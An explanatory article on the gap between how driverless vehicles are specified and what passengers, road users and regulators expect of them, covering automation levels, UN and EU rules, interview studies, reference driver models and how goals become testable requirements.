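# The gap between how driverless vehicles are designed to behave and what people expect of them

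## What changes when no driver can take over

A driverless vehicle is a road vehicle that an automated driving system drives, with no backup driver on board to take over when the system fails or asks for help. Robotaxis are the best-known kind. Their fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen cities, according to an International Energy Agency count in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

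When a water main bursts or a police officer waves traffic the wrong way down a street, the driver of an ordinary car decides what to do. The designers of a driverless vehicle have to settle such things beforehand, and people expect many things of the vehicle that nobody has written down. Engineers build the system from a specification, a set of explicit requirements, and test it against the same document. The semantic gap is safety engineers' term for the difference between the behaviour they intend, much of it unstated, and the behaviour in the specification.

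### Who drives, and who deals with trouble

The driving task is everything a driver does in real time to get through traffic, including steering, braking, watching the road, reacting to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, divided the task by time scale. Operational functions took milliseconds (a steering correction) and tactical functions took seconds (picking a lane, accepting a gap). The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) dropped the time scales and now describes tactical functions as perceiving the surroundings and planning, deciding on and carrying out manoeuvres. Most of what people would call a driver's judgement is tactical.

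The industry classifies driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles of the person and the system in the driving task and in the fallback, which is what happens when the system can't continue driving normally.

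- At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and does everything else.
- At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
- At Level 4 the system performs the whole driving task and the fallback as well. Driverless vehicles belong here.

A Level 4 system drives itself only inside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. When it cannot or should not continue a trip, it is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. Recent UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition" for this state. The driving that gets the vehicle there is called the minimal risk manoeuvre.

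Each level of the scale describes the role that the design gives a person, regardless of what that person actually does, so a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a comment on the draft UN rules, points out that a feature that doesn't need a fallback user may well operate in a vehicle with people in it. Those people are passengers, and the design cannot rely on them to take over.

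### What the semantic gap is a gap between

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) places the gap between what people intend a system to do and what its specification covers. The gap opens when their intentions, many of them implicit or ambiguous, go beyond the explicit and concrete specification. The paper describes this as a risk during design that continues once vehicles are on the road, because makers keep amending the specification.

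The term is a little older. Bergenhem, Johansson and colleagues (2015) used it in *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles*, which concerns ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. They observed that an automated vehicle's tasks are partly implicit, which makes it harder to argue at each phase of the work that the safety requirements are complete and correct. They called this an increasing semantic gap and recommended more steps of requirement refinement, which means gradually turning broad goals into detailed requirements.

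Later papers use "semantic gap" more loosely. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean the discrepancy between implied and realised functionality. This is broader than Burton and colleagues' definition, which would not count a defective pedestrian detector as a semantic gap if the vehicle's specification were flawless. *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* (Woodlief) uses the term for the distance between a requirement in human terms and the raw data that sensors deliver.

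Much of the confusion goes away if one distinguishes between what people expect, what the maker intends, what the specification requires, and what the built vehicle does. For example, people expect a car to get out of an ambulance's way. The maker might intend the same, and the specification might require the car to pull over when it detects a siren from behind, but the built vehicle could still fail to do so.

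Suppose an ambulance is stuck behind a stationary robotaxi. The scene would look the same to a bystander whichever of several causes was responsible. The maker may have intended the car to stop wherever it was, not knowing that ambulance crews want the lane clear, so the intention differed from the expectation. Alternatively, the maker intended the right thing, but the requirement covered only sirens from behind and this ambulance first came from a side street. This is the semantic gap in its strict sense. A third possibility is that the requirement was sound but the microphones missed the siren. The expectations themselves may also conflict, if the ambulance crew wants the car on the pavement and the people walking there do not.

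The repairs differ, though, because a missing requirement has to be written, whereas a vehicle that cannot detect a sound needs better equipment, such as microphones. Public records of incidents often do not show which kind of failure occurred. Ullrich and colleagues list incidents in the United States in which automated vehicles got stuck in wet concrete, hit a pedestrian in a complex situation or failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. They offer these as signs of the semantic gap, without establishing where each one began. In the concrete incident, there may have been no requirement about fresh concrete, or the perception software may have mistaken the concrete for road. The list is therefore good evidence that the vehicles did not behave as people expected, but weak evidence about the specification.

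Regulators also state expectations, usually in broad terms. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, and WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. Under a United Nations notice (2026), parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle approval have six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The EU similarly treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Few people would object to either standard, but neither specifies details such as how far to pull over for an ambulance, so someone still has to turn the standard into requirements.

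### Three causes

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three root causes, one of which is the complexity of the vehicle's surroundings. City streets hold many road users of different sizes, speeds and abilities. The streets also change as new kinds of transport arrive and as people adapt how they walk and drive around automated vehicles. Engineers call such surroundings an open context, meaning that they are too varied and changeable for anyone to describe completely at design time.

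Another cause is the complexity of the system. An urban vehicle needs several kinds of sensor, because each has weaknesses that another can cover, and software to merge their data, predict what other road users will do and choose an action. Burton and colleagues think machine learning does not solve the specification problem, even though it lets engineers train a component on examples where they would struggle to write rules. In their illustration, a trained component gives an 83% probability that an object in one video frame is a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives 26% for a person and 67% for a road sign. Engineers who don't write down the intended behaviour must still show later that the learned behaviour matches it, with no written standard for comparison.

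The remaining cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) attribute the difficulty to the system taking over the decision without the human's understanding of its context. Ullrich and colleagues give the example of a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons end. The sensors may report the same stretch of free road there as they would beside a motorway queue. A human driver slows down by the school without a written requirement to do so, knowing that children may step out between the parked cars.

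Designers can reduce all three causes of the gap by limiting where the vehicle drives, restricting and cross-checking its learned components, and handing decisions back to a person or stopping the vehicle. These measures can make the vehicle less useful or more expensive. For a driverless vehicle, the transfer of decisions from driver to vehicle matters most, because omissions that were tolerable when a driver could take over become hazards.

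### From a gap the driver fills to a gap nobody fills

*Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* describes how the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 divides responsibility in a car with a driver. The safety work on each function need only cover that function as the maker has defined it, and the driver is responsible for anything outside it. The requirements for a lane-keeping function can therefore be limited to lane keeping. They need not cover a mattress falling off the lorry in front, because the driver is responsible for responding to it.

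Regulators make the same allowance. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, covers driver assistance at Level 2. Its introduction acknowledges that these systems are not designed for every situation and may not fully comply with traffic rules, which are complex and vary between countries, but the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". The wording of the requirements reflects this. The system "shall" do some things and "shall aim to" do others, where success may not always be possible or appropriate. The second kind of requirement deliberately allows for the system to fall short and relies on the driver to compensate.

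A Level 2 driver does not always pay attention. The same regulation warns that drivers tend to supervise a system less closely the better it works. The driver is therefore an imperfect safeguard, and removing them is not purely a loss, but they are responsible for handling every situation the specification leaves out.

Without a driver, the requirements must cover the situations they used to leave to the driver. The vehicle has to be safe the whole time it drives itself, which is why *Defining Autonomous Functions* argues for a wider hazard analysis that checks whether all the vehicle's functions together fulfil its specification. The *ESPLANADE Public Report* (2020), from the Swedish research programme FFI, states that because the system has complete control while active, arguing that the vehicle is safe is a significantly different problem from doing so for a manually driven one. If the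 specification omits a situation, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h keeps moving, and its software turns whatever the sensors deliver into an output that nobody chose.

Engineers could leave it to a human driver to decide when to break a traffic law. Without a driver, someone has to write down when the vehicle may do so, even for situations that seem minor. For example, an obstacle may block the lane on a road with a solid center line. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and cross the line. A vehicle that never crosses solid lines would stop, and Burton and colleagues point out that such rigid rule-keeping can surprise other drivers and lead to a rear-end collision.

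The hardest gaps to fill in the specification concern situations where the vehicle has no safe option. A driver-assistance system can usually respond to a fault by switching off and handing control to the driver. A driverless vehicle has no driver to take over, so it usually stops instead, but sometimes it cannot stop in time or can stop only somewhere dangerous. Burton and colleagues conclude that a Level 4 specification must cover what the system should do in all situations, "even when a completely safe state may not be able to be reached".

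The situations they think need specifying are duller and far more common than the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to steer a runaway vehicle towards one person or five. They consider that problem a poor guide to design. Makers try to avoid such dilemmas through cautious, predictive driving. If a crash is unavoidable, they fall back on strategies such as hitting with as little kinetic energy as possible.

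Nobody can meet a literal requirement to handle "all situations", since city surroundings cannot be completely specified, according to the same article. The regulations require less. UNECE describes an automated driving system as one that can manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its operational design domain. The European Commission requires manufacturers to select nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and the critical ones include unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. Its rules also provide for control strategies, which are general responses to a class of conditions, such as reducing speed in bad weather or starting a minimal risk manoeuvre at the edge of the domain. Unlike a list of cases, a general response also applies to situations no one foresaw, but it will sometimes be wrong. For example, stopping when unsure is sensible in a car park but dangerous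 on a level crossing.

Applying ISO 26262 alone would not reveal a mistake of that kind, because the standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A vehicle that stops on the tracks as its requirements specify has not malfunctioned. Engineers call this shortcoming a functional insufficiency, since it can cause harm even when no part is broken.

### A camera fails at speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, in the middle lane of a motorway when its forward camera fails. Who or what has to deal with the fault depends on the car's level of automation.

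| Decision | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and braking in the next few seconds | Driver | System, until the person takes over | System |
| Whether to continue, slow down or stop | Driver | Person after taking over; system if nobody responds | System |
| Where to stop | Driver | Person after taking over; system if nobody responds | System |
| What to do if every available stop is dangerous | Driver | Person after taking over; system if nobody responds | System, as its makers have specified or failed to specify |

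At Level 2 the specification can be short. The system has to detect the fault, warn the driver and let the driver take over. UNECE's regulation says it must never limit the driver's ability to intervene and must monitor whether the driver is engaged. The requirements don't cover whether to stop on the hard shoulder or continue to the next exit.

Level 3 adds a handover to a person who may have been looking at something else. If that person takes ten seconds to get back into the task, the car travels 300 metres, and the remaining sensors must be good enough to drive on for that distance. This is a new requirement on hardware as well as software. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's summary of the new UN rules, the system must also verify that the person is ready before transferring control, and must bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition by itself if the person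 does not respond. A Level 3 system therefore already needs a plan for having no driver, though its makers can hope it is rarely used.

At Level 4 that plan is the only one. Under the European Commission's rules, a component failure may lead to normal or emergency operation, depending on whether the minimum safety level is preserved, so the maker has to set a threshold for how serious a failure can be. Losing one of several cameras in clear daylight might fall below that threshold, and losing the same camera in heavy rain might fall above it. If the vehicle has to stop, the specification has to rank the next exit, the hard shoulder and the current lane, and limit how far the vehicle may drive with impaired sensing to reach a better place. It also has to cover a shoulder blocked by a broken-down van and a tunnel with no shoulder. Stopping in the lane exposes the passengers to traffic from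 behind, while driving on endangers whoever is ahead. A human driver would choose in a second or two and might not be able to explain why afterwards, but an engineer has to rank the options months earlier, for a road they may never have seen.

Nor can anyone take over the driving partway through. The EU rules allow an operator, on board or remote, to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, but not to drive. Once the vehicle has stopped, the operator may also request that it move to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h. The parts must also be more reliable, Burton and colleagues add, because there is no driver to notice a faulty component and switch the system off.

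According to SAE's comment, the UN rules require both kinds of feature, with and without a fallback user, to aim to stop in a safe location when they leave their operational design domain. But SAE's *ADS: Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), a companion proposal on which events manufacturers must report, noted that the draft neither defined an unsafe stop location nor required a report when a vehicle reached its mitigated risk condition in one. On that reading, a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may have complied with the rules, even though most drivers who had to swerve around it would think it had not.

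The driver who once made that choice was also the person others could blame or sue. Burton and colleagues name two further gaps that arise without a driver: a responsibility gap, where nobody had enough control or knowledge to deserve moral blame for what the vehicle did, and a liability gap, where injured people may have to bear their own losses.

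## Finding out how people expect the vehicle to behave

Before engineers can write a useful requirement about ambulances, somebody has to ask ambulance crews what they need from the cars in front. The crews know this from experience but seldom have a reason to write it down for a car maker. Cyclists likewise know when a car is too close, and road workers expect drivers to follow the cones even where the painted lines lead elsewhere. Anyone specifying a driverless vehicle therefore has to decide whose expectations count and how to collect them.

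### Whose expectations count

Passengers are the easiest group to ask because the operator can contact them after a ride. People outside the vehicle are harder to reach because they never signed up for the service, and some, such as fire crews, mostly encounter the vehicle after something has gone wrong.

| Group | Something they expect | How a developer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | To get out beside a pavement, not a guardrail | Interviews, ride diaries, complaints |
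| Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers | To tell from the car's movement whether it will give way | Recordings of traffic, experiments, interviews |
| Police and fire crews | That cars will hold back behind a patrol car weaving across the lanes, and keep off fire hoses | Joint exercises, written procedures, debriefs after incidents |
| Schools | That cars will stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing | Traffic law, talks with school districts, footage from buses |
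| Road workers | That cars will obey cones and hand signals | Site visits, traffic-control manuals |
| Lawmakers | That cars will obey traffic law and drive at least as safely as a good driver | Statutes, regulations, court rulings |

These methods produce different kinds of evidence. A recording of a junction shows what drivers do there, while interviews with the same drivers show what they believe they do or would like others to do.

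### What drivers will do, ought to do and could do

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of expectation. An empirical expectation is a belief that people will behave in a certain way, usually because they have done so before, while a normative expectation is a belief that they should. The paper takes these two terms from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri and adds furtherance expectations, which are beliefs about what road users could do to make traffic safer or smoother than it is now.

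The main example is a minor collision on a freeway. You might predict that the other driver will drive off, which is an empirical expectation. You might also think that both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder, which is a normative expectation. Some researchers and police forces would rather have both cars take the next exit before stopping, because cars on the shoulder can cause a second crash. This preference is a furtherance expectation, and it becomes normative as more people come to see taking the exit as a duty.

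A driverless vehicle needs empirical expectations to predict other people, but it should not copy everything it predicts. In the United States, 30% of the drivers killed in 2022 had a blood alcohol level above 0.08%, so the software has to allow for drunk drivers. Other people also have empirical expectations of the vehicle. If most drivers in a city go through a light that has just turned yellow, the driver behind a robotaxi will expect it to go too, and may hit it when it stops, as it should.

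Fraade-Blanar and colleagues base their standard of good driving, "Drivership", on expectations of how vehicles should drive that society broadly shares and current technology can meet. They illustrate the technical condition with braking from 60 mph. The average car needed 132 feet to stop in 2021, and one sports car has managed 86. Requiring a stop within 75 feet would therefore be infeasible, while 125 feet would be reasonable and 175 feet too lax. Driving must be safe to meet the standard, but it doesn't have to be courteous.

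Society does not always have a settled view for designers to adopt. In a survey the paper cites, 19% of respondents thought hands-free phone calls while driving were dangerous, but 42% supported a law against them. A norm that sounds sensible can also do harm. If insurers charge more to drivers who brake hard, some will hesitate to do so when it would prevent a crash.

Four of the paper's seven main authors work for Waymo, the American robotaxi company, and the others work at Santa Clara University, West Virginia University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The paper's distinctions are useful whoever drew them, but its feasibility condition deserves some caution, because a developer knows more than anyone else about what its cars can do and also gains the most from a modest estimate of it.

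The paper also uses Tennant and colleagues' (2021) division of road rules into four layers. Physics determines what drivers can do, law what they must do, advice what they should do, and custom what they tend to do. For example, friction sets a car's shortest possible stopping distance on a wet road. The law may require only a safe distance from the car in front, official advice may recommend doubling the dry-weather gap, and most drivers may leave less than that. A specification has to give a number for the gap, but each layer leads to a different one.

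### What passengers report

Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people who had ridden in Chinese robotaxis within the previous six months. Sixteen had used Apollo Go, run by the technology company Baidu. Some participants had taken a single ride, and one had taken more than a hundred. The interviews took place by voice call in October and November 2025 and lasted just under an hour on average. The researchers also took 22 rides themselves and kept diaries, partly to check what participants had told them.

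Inflexible driving was one of the main complaints. One passenger said the car kept letting others go first and recalled seeing it stand still for more than 30 minutes. Another, in Wuhan, described constant hard braking as human drivers cut in. A passenger in Chongqing said a taxi driver would make a quick U-turn over a solid line where the robotaxi might drive another kilometre to turn legally. This passenger wanted "a middle ground between rules and flexibility", with a clear boundary and no risk to passengers.

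Not everyone wanted the car to drive more assertively. One woman found the slow driving reassuring after rides with human drivers who sped and rushed through yellow lights. A man who expected the car to drive cautiously was shocked when it cut into another lane.

Participants also missed the small courtesies of human drivers, such as flashing the headlights to say thank you or sounding the horn briefly on a blind bend. The Chongqing passenger had noticed that human drivers get ready to move as soon as the brake lights ahead go out. The robotaxi waited until the car in front was fully under way, by which time another driver might have taken the gap. Several participants wanted the car to explain sudden stops, and one said the existing system seemed to repeat the same sentence about complex traffic.

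The best argument for doing such interviews is that a specification drawn only from traffic law would omit most of this. Interviews can show that an expectation exists but not how common it is, particularly when every participant is between 19 and 29 and has chosen to ride. The researchers stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes, so they had probably covered the views of people like these, but older passengers or people who refuse to ride might raise quite different points.

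Passengers can also be wrong about the vehicle. Some participants thought that the cabin camera was only for calls and did not record. One said that robotaxis cannot judge whether a pedestrian wants to cross. This fairly describes how the ride felt, but it is weak evidence about the software, which may have predicted the pedestrian's intention correctly and made the car wait anyway.

Interviews are even less suited to finding out how pedestrians and other drivers misread a driverless vehicle, because people who misjudge a car often don't realise it. Researchers would need a controlled experiment. They could show people the same car braking early or late as it approaches a crossing, record when each person would step out, and compare that with what the car was about to do.

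### A cyclist and a double yellow line

The driving that passengers ask for also affects other people. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about a conflict between several people's interests. The experts' fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology.

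The experts first answered open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, including safety, legal compliance, fairness, comfort, local custom and efficiency. A designer could use these categories as a checklist when reviewing a requirement.

The experts then watched a video of an automated car catching up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines prohibited crossing into the empty oncoming lane, and the passenger had an important meeting to get to. The researchers asked what would happen next. Some experts answered with a prediction, which is an empirical expectation, and some added what they thought the car should do, which is a normative one.

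Those who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Only one expert said that it *should* stay there, and this was the only one with a background in the legal aspects of automated vehicles. Several others thought it should overtake, because following would hold up traffic, frustrate the people in the car and make the cyclist nervous. Experts cited safety on both sides, since overtaking is risky but so is a queue of impatient drivers.

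The questions asked for predictions, and the "should" answers came only from experts who volunteered them, so the result is not a vote of 17 to one for crossing the line. Part of the disagreement was about the facts of the case. At least five experts described a human driver taking over to overtake, which cannot happen in a driverless vehicle. Another expected the car to overtake on the grounds that British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

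Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should come first and that a vehicle may depart from the law within limits when strict compliance would undermine other important values. This fits what their experts told them, but a panel with only one legal specialist may undervalue the case for obeying the rules, which several members did make. People can predict what a car will do if it keeps to the law, and a cyclist who trusts drivers not to cross a double line may not expect to be overtaken.

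Stated expectations of any kind are weak evidence because people don't have to bear the consequences of what they ask for. A passenger can ask for faster driving without having to face the cyclist it endangers. People also tend to treat their own driving as the model. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite one study whose participants described good driving in terms of how they themselves drove.

### What the law expects

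Lawmakers put their expectations in writing. Some laws require the vehicle to obey traffic rules, and others require it to drive as well as a good human driver.

California does the former. In the 2022 text that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues quote, the manufacturer must certify that the vehicle follows the state's Vehicle Code and local rules throughout its operational design domain, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users. The exception would cover swerving over a solid line to avoid a child, but not making a U-turn to save the passenger a kilometre. In the cyclist case, the manufacturer would have to show that crossing the double line was necessary for safety, so the passenger's meeting would not count as a reason.

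Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines both approaches. Under the Act, a vehicle travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, so the standard allows for some infractions. The Act also requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at making vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

The United Nations uses the same two adjectives in the opposite order. Its Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, already measured systems against a competent and careful driver. The rules adopted in June 2026, a global technical regulation (GTR No. 26) and UN Regulation No. 185, extend this standard to Levels 3, 4 and 5. According to a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and may not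 rely on software that modifies itself by learning on the road. The January draft also required systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

News reports often shorten the phrase. UN News (2026), for instance, leaves out "careful" and refers only to "a competent human driver". But the two words describe different abilities. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of the research, interprets "careful" as noticing risks in good time and "competent" as handling the vehicle very well, especially in critical situations. A driver who speeds past a school and then brakes expertly is competent but not careful. The survey also warns that too careful a reference driver would make the vehicle too conservative to get people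 around.

Taken alone, the EU's comparison with a manually driven vehicle sets a lower standard than the UN phrase, because some drivers are tired, drunk or looking at their phones.

Engineers cannot tell from these phrases when a vehicle should brake, and the new UN rules contain few fixed tests. At a meeting in March 2026, recorded by the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that its system matches a careful driver, and to do so it needs to describe what such a driver would do.

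*Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) criticises simulated tests for concentrating on collisions and proposes a framework for assessing driving behaviour more broadly, both in testing and after deployment. It describes the careful and competent driver through ten qualities, including patience, anticipation and communication. These qualities cover much more of what passengers and cyclists care about than a collision test does, but somebody still has to decide how much patience is enough at a busy junction.

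### Reference drivers in software

Engineers can make the standard exact by writing a program that reacts as a good driver supposedly would. They run this reference driver and the automated system through the same simulated situation. If the reference driver avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too. UN Regulation No 157 offers two such models as guidance for three motorway situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

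The competent and careful driver model (CCDM), documented by the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association, uses fixed thresholds. For cut-ins, the modelled driver ignores a car in the next lane while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the middle of its lane. Once the car strays further, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, but brakes only if the two cars would otherwise collide in less than two seconds. The braking is hard, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds.

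The delay can cause a crash at close range. Suppose the model is driving 10 m/s faster than a car 20 metres ahead in the next lane, and that car starts to move over. In the 1.15 seconds before the model brakes, the gap shrinks to 8.5 metres. The model needs about 9.5 metres to lose the extra speed, so it hits the other car at a relative speed of roughly 14 km/h. A driver who noticed the drift and braked a fifth of a second sooner would narrowly avoid the crash.

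With the fuzzy safety model (FSM), Mattas and colleagues tried to represent a driver who anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The model checks whether the other car is moving into its path and whether the gap is becoming unsafe, then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The first score rises when the model is no longer driving defensively, and the second rises when a crash is imminent. While the second score is zero, braking increases with the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². When the second score is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s². Like the CCDM, the FSM can only brake, not steer.

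Waymo researchers developed another model, NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), which represents how an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict would respond to an impending collision. This benchmark is demanding compared with the general population of drivers, who are sometimes drunk or looking away. But it covers only the response to a conflict that has already begun, and a careful driver might have slowed down early enough to avoid the conflict.

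*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the two UN models against real drivers. The data came from a large American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. The researchers narrowed 685 recorded conflicts with cars cutting in or merging to 38 near-crashes suitable for reconstruction. In each one, they replaced the human driver's braking with the model's, keeping the car at a constant speed until the model started to brake. The other car always followed its original path.

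The CCDM generally braked later than the human drivers did, and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The FSM generally braked much earlier, possibly because it overreacted to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the CCDM does not behave like the competent and careful driver it is supposed to represent, that the FSM seems too careful, and that both need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them.

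The sample somewhat favours the human drivers, because all of them had avoided a crash. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so excluding them is unlikely to explain the CCDM's late braking. The sample also excluded distracted drivers, which makes the comparison with a standard of careful driving fairer. Drivers who swerved instead of braking were excluded too, so the result applies only to conflicts that people resolve by braking.

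A benchmark that reacts more slowly than an attentive human would classify some avoidable crashes as unpreventable, so an automated system would not be faulted for them. If the benchmark reacts too readily, a vehicle tuned to imitate it might brake for every wobble in the next lane, which is close to what the passenger in Wuhan complained about. Both UN models also cover only a few motorway situations, and not how to pass a school or make room for an ambulance, which a city robotaxi has to do every week. Such questions need broader rules, including the formal safety models that engineers use to turn expectations into requirements.

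### When expectations conflict

People want a driverless vehicle to be safe, lawful and useful, and designers often have to give up some of one for another. A vehicle is less useful if it takes a long detour to make a legal U-turn, or if it waits for a very large gap to be safe. When an obstacle blocks the lane beside a solid line, obeying the law by not crossing the line can be dangerous.

Human drivers resolve these conflicts case by case, and differ from one another. A fleet applies the same answer at every junction in the city, so a slight preference in the software can change how the streets work. For instance, traffic law often gives pedestrians more priority than drivers do. A fleet that followed the law exactly would yield more than people are used to, and pedestrians who learned this might step out more boldly. A fleet that imitated human drivers would make it harder to change their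 habit of yielding less than the law requires. Neither option is neutral, and the manufacturer will choose between them unless someone else does.

Burton and colleagues propose a procedure for such decisions, based on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "reflective equilibrium". A group starts with judgements about particular cases, compares them with its general principles and factual beliefs, and revises whichever it is less sure of until they all fit together. In the case of the cyclist, the group might judge that the car should overtake, but notice that this conflicts with a principle of never crossing a double line. It could change the judgement or amend the principle to allow crossing under stated conditions, such as a clear view of the oncoming lane for a given distance. Those conditions could then go into the specification.

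The group would consist of people who understand the technology, know city driving and have nothing to gain from the outcome. They would join design teams with experts from several fields, possibly including lawyers. Burton and colleagues want them to focus on boundary scenarios, such as exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle, because hazards tend to arise at the edges of what people expect. Engineers could find these scenarios by using a simulator to search for situations where harm is likely whatever the vehicle does, then replay each one with different speeds and distances. The group's verdicts would build up a set of reference situations. The group might sometimes decide to restrict what the vehicle does or to accept a higher risk.

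Burton and colleagues offer this as a sketch and name some of its limits. The discussions need a deadline so that the group agrees before the technology changes. Regulators should ideally oversee the process, but most are not used to doing so. The process also does not settle who is responsible for events after the design phase. Another difficulty is that a small group can reach a coherent view that the public rejects. Requiring members to be disinterested and technically informed could also exclude the people whose expectations are most likely to be missing, such as fire officers and blind pedestrians, so the group would need to hear from them as witnesses.

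The procedure is meant for realistic conflicts, and Burton and colleagues expect it to rule out the trolley problem early. Their objection is partly philosophical, because the thought experiment holds everything constant except the number of people on each track, whereas on a real street a wet surface or where a child is looking can change the right decision. They also cite Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which concluded that manufacturers should design vehicles to avoid dilemmas and that the public should know the vehicles' limits.

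Members of the public may still want an answer to the trolley dilemma. Deng and He cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which users considered the dilemma highly relevant to robotaxis and preferred a vehicle that puts its passengers first. Pedestrians have reason to disagree, because such a vehicle could protect its passengers at their expense. A milder version of the question arises on ordinary trips. If a car passes a cyclist with 1 metre of clearance instead of 1.5, it stays further from oncoming traffic but puts the cyclist at greater risk. Almost every such pass ends without harm, but over millions of them the clearance affects who gets hurt. Designers need a policy on clearance, and the trolley dilemma is little help in choosing the distance because it assumes that someone will certainly die either way.

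### A draft standard for grading behaviour

The engineering association IEEE is working on a standard for judging whether a vehicle's behaviour matches what people want. It authorised the project, P3474, on 22 May 2024, and the *Draft Standard for Human Intentions and Artificial Intelligence Alignment in Autonomous Driving* is still a draft. According to the page of the *Autonomous Agent Alignment Working Group*, which is writing it, the standard is meant to define a minimum set of driving scenarios and grade several possible behaviours in each. For example, behaviour A might be what people most expect, B unexpected but acceptable, and C unacceptable. The standard is also meant to specify data, methods and metrics for the evaluation, and to set minimum requirements for alignment and for how interpretable the system is.

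Grades like these would suit the many situations where more than one response is tolerable, and would let a tester record that a car did something odd without failing it. But the working group would have to choose between conflicting views of what the car should do. In the case of the cyclist, the legal expert in Suryana and colleagues' study would presumably give an A to staying behind the double line and a C to crossing it, while several of the other experts might give the A to overtaking.

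## Turning expected behaviour into requirements

Once a developer has decided what a robotaxi should do, engineers need that decision in a form they can build and testers can check. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) calls the starting point of this work norm behaviour and the result target behaviour. Norm behaviour is what law, society and ethics demand of a vehicle in general, and these demands may conflict. Target behaviour is what the vehicle shall do in a particular scenario, after somebody has settled the conflicts.

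Suppose a delivery van has double-parked on a city street with one lane each way and a solid centre line. The van's hazard lights are flashing, nobody is at the wheel, and it blocks most of the lane a robotaxi is using. Local law allows drivers to cross the line only when necessary to pass an obstruction.

### From a goal to a test

A developer might start with the goal of getting past stationary vehicles without endangering anyone or holding up traffic for long. This goal is too vague to test, because testers would disagree about whether a car that waited for 20 seconds should fail.

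A University of York blog post describes how to make such goals more specific. Engineers list the scenarios that could arise, including the other road users, the surroundings and the weather. They look for hazards in each scenario, then set safety goals and criteria for meeting them. *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, a pattern published by the Austrian research institute AIT, splits a safety goal into requirements for sensing, planning and acting, and derives test cases from those requirements.

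| Step | The double-parked van |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get past stationary vehicles safely and without long delays |
| Scenario | Two-way street, solid line, van in the lane, bus approaching |
| Hazard | The robotaxi is still in the oncoming lane when the bus arrives |
| Safety goal | Enter the oncoming lane only if there is time to leave it before an oncoming vehicle gets close |
| Sensing requirement | Detect oncoming vehicles at a stated distance |
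| Planning requirement | Wait if an oncoming vehicle is closer than that |
| Acting requirement | Stay within a stated number of centimetres of the planned path |
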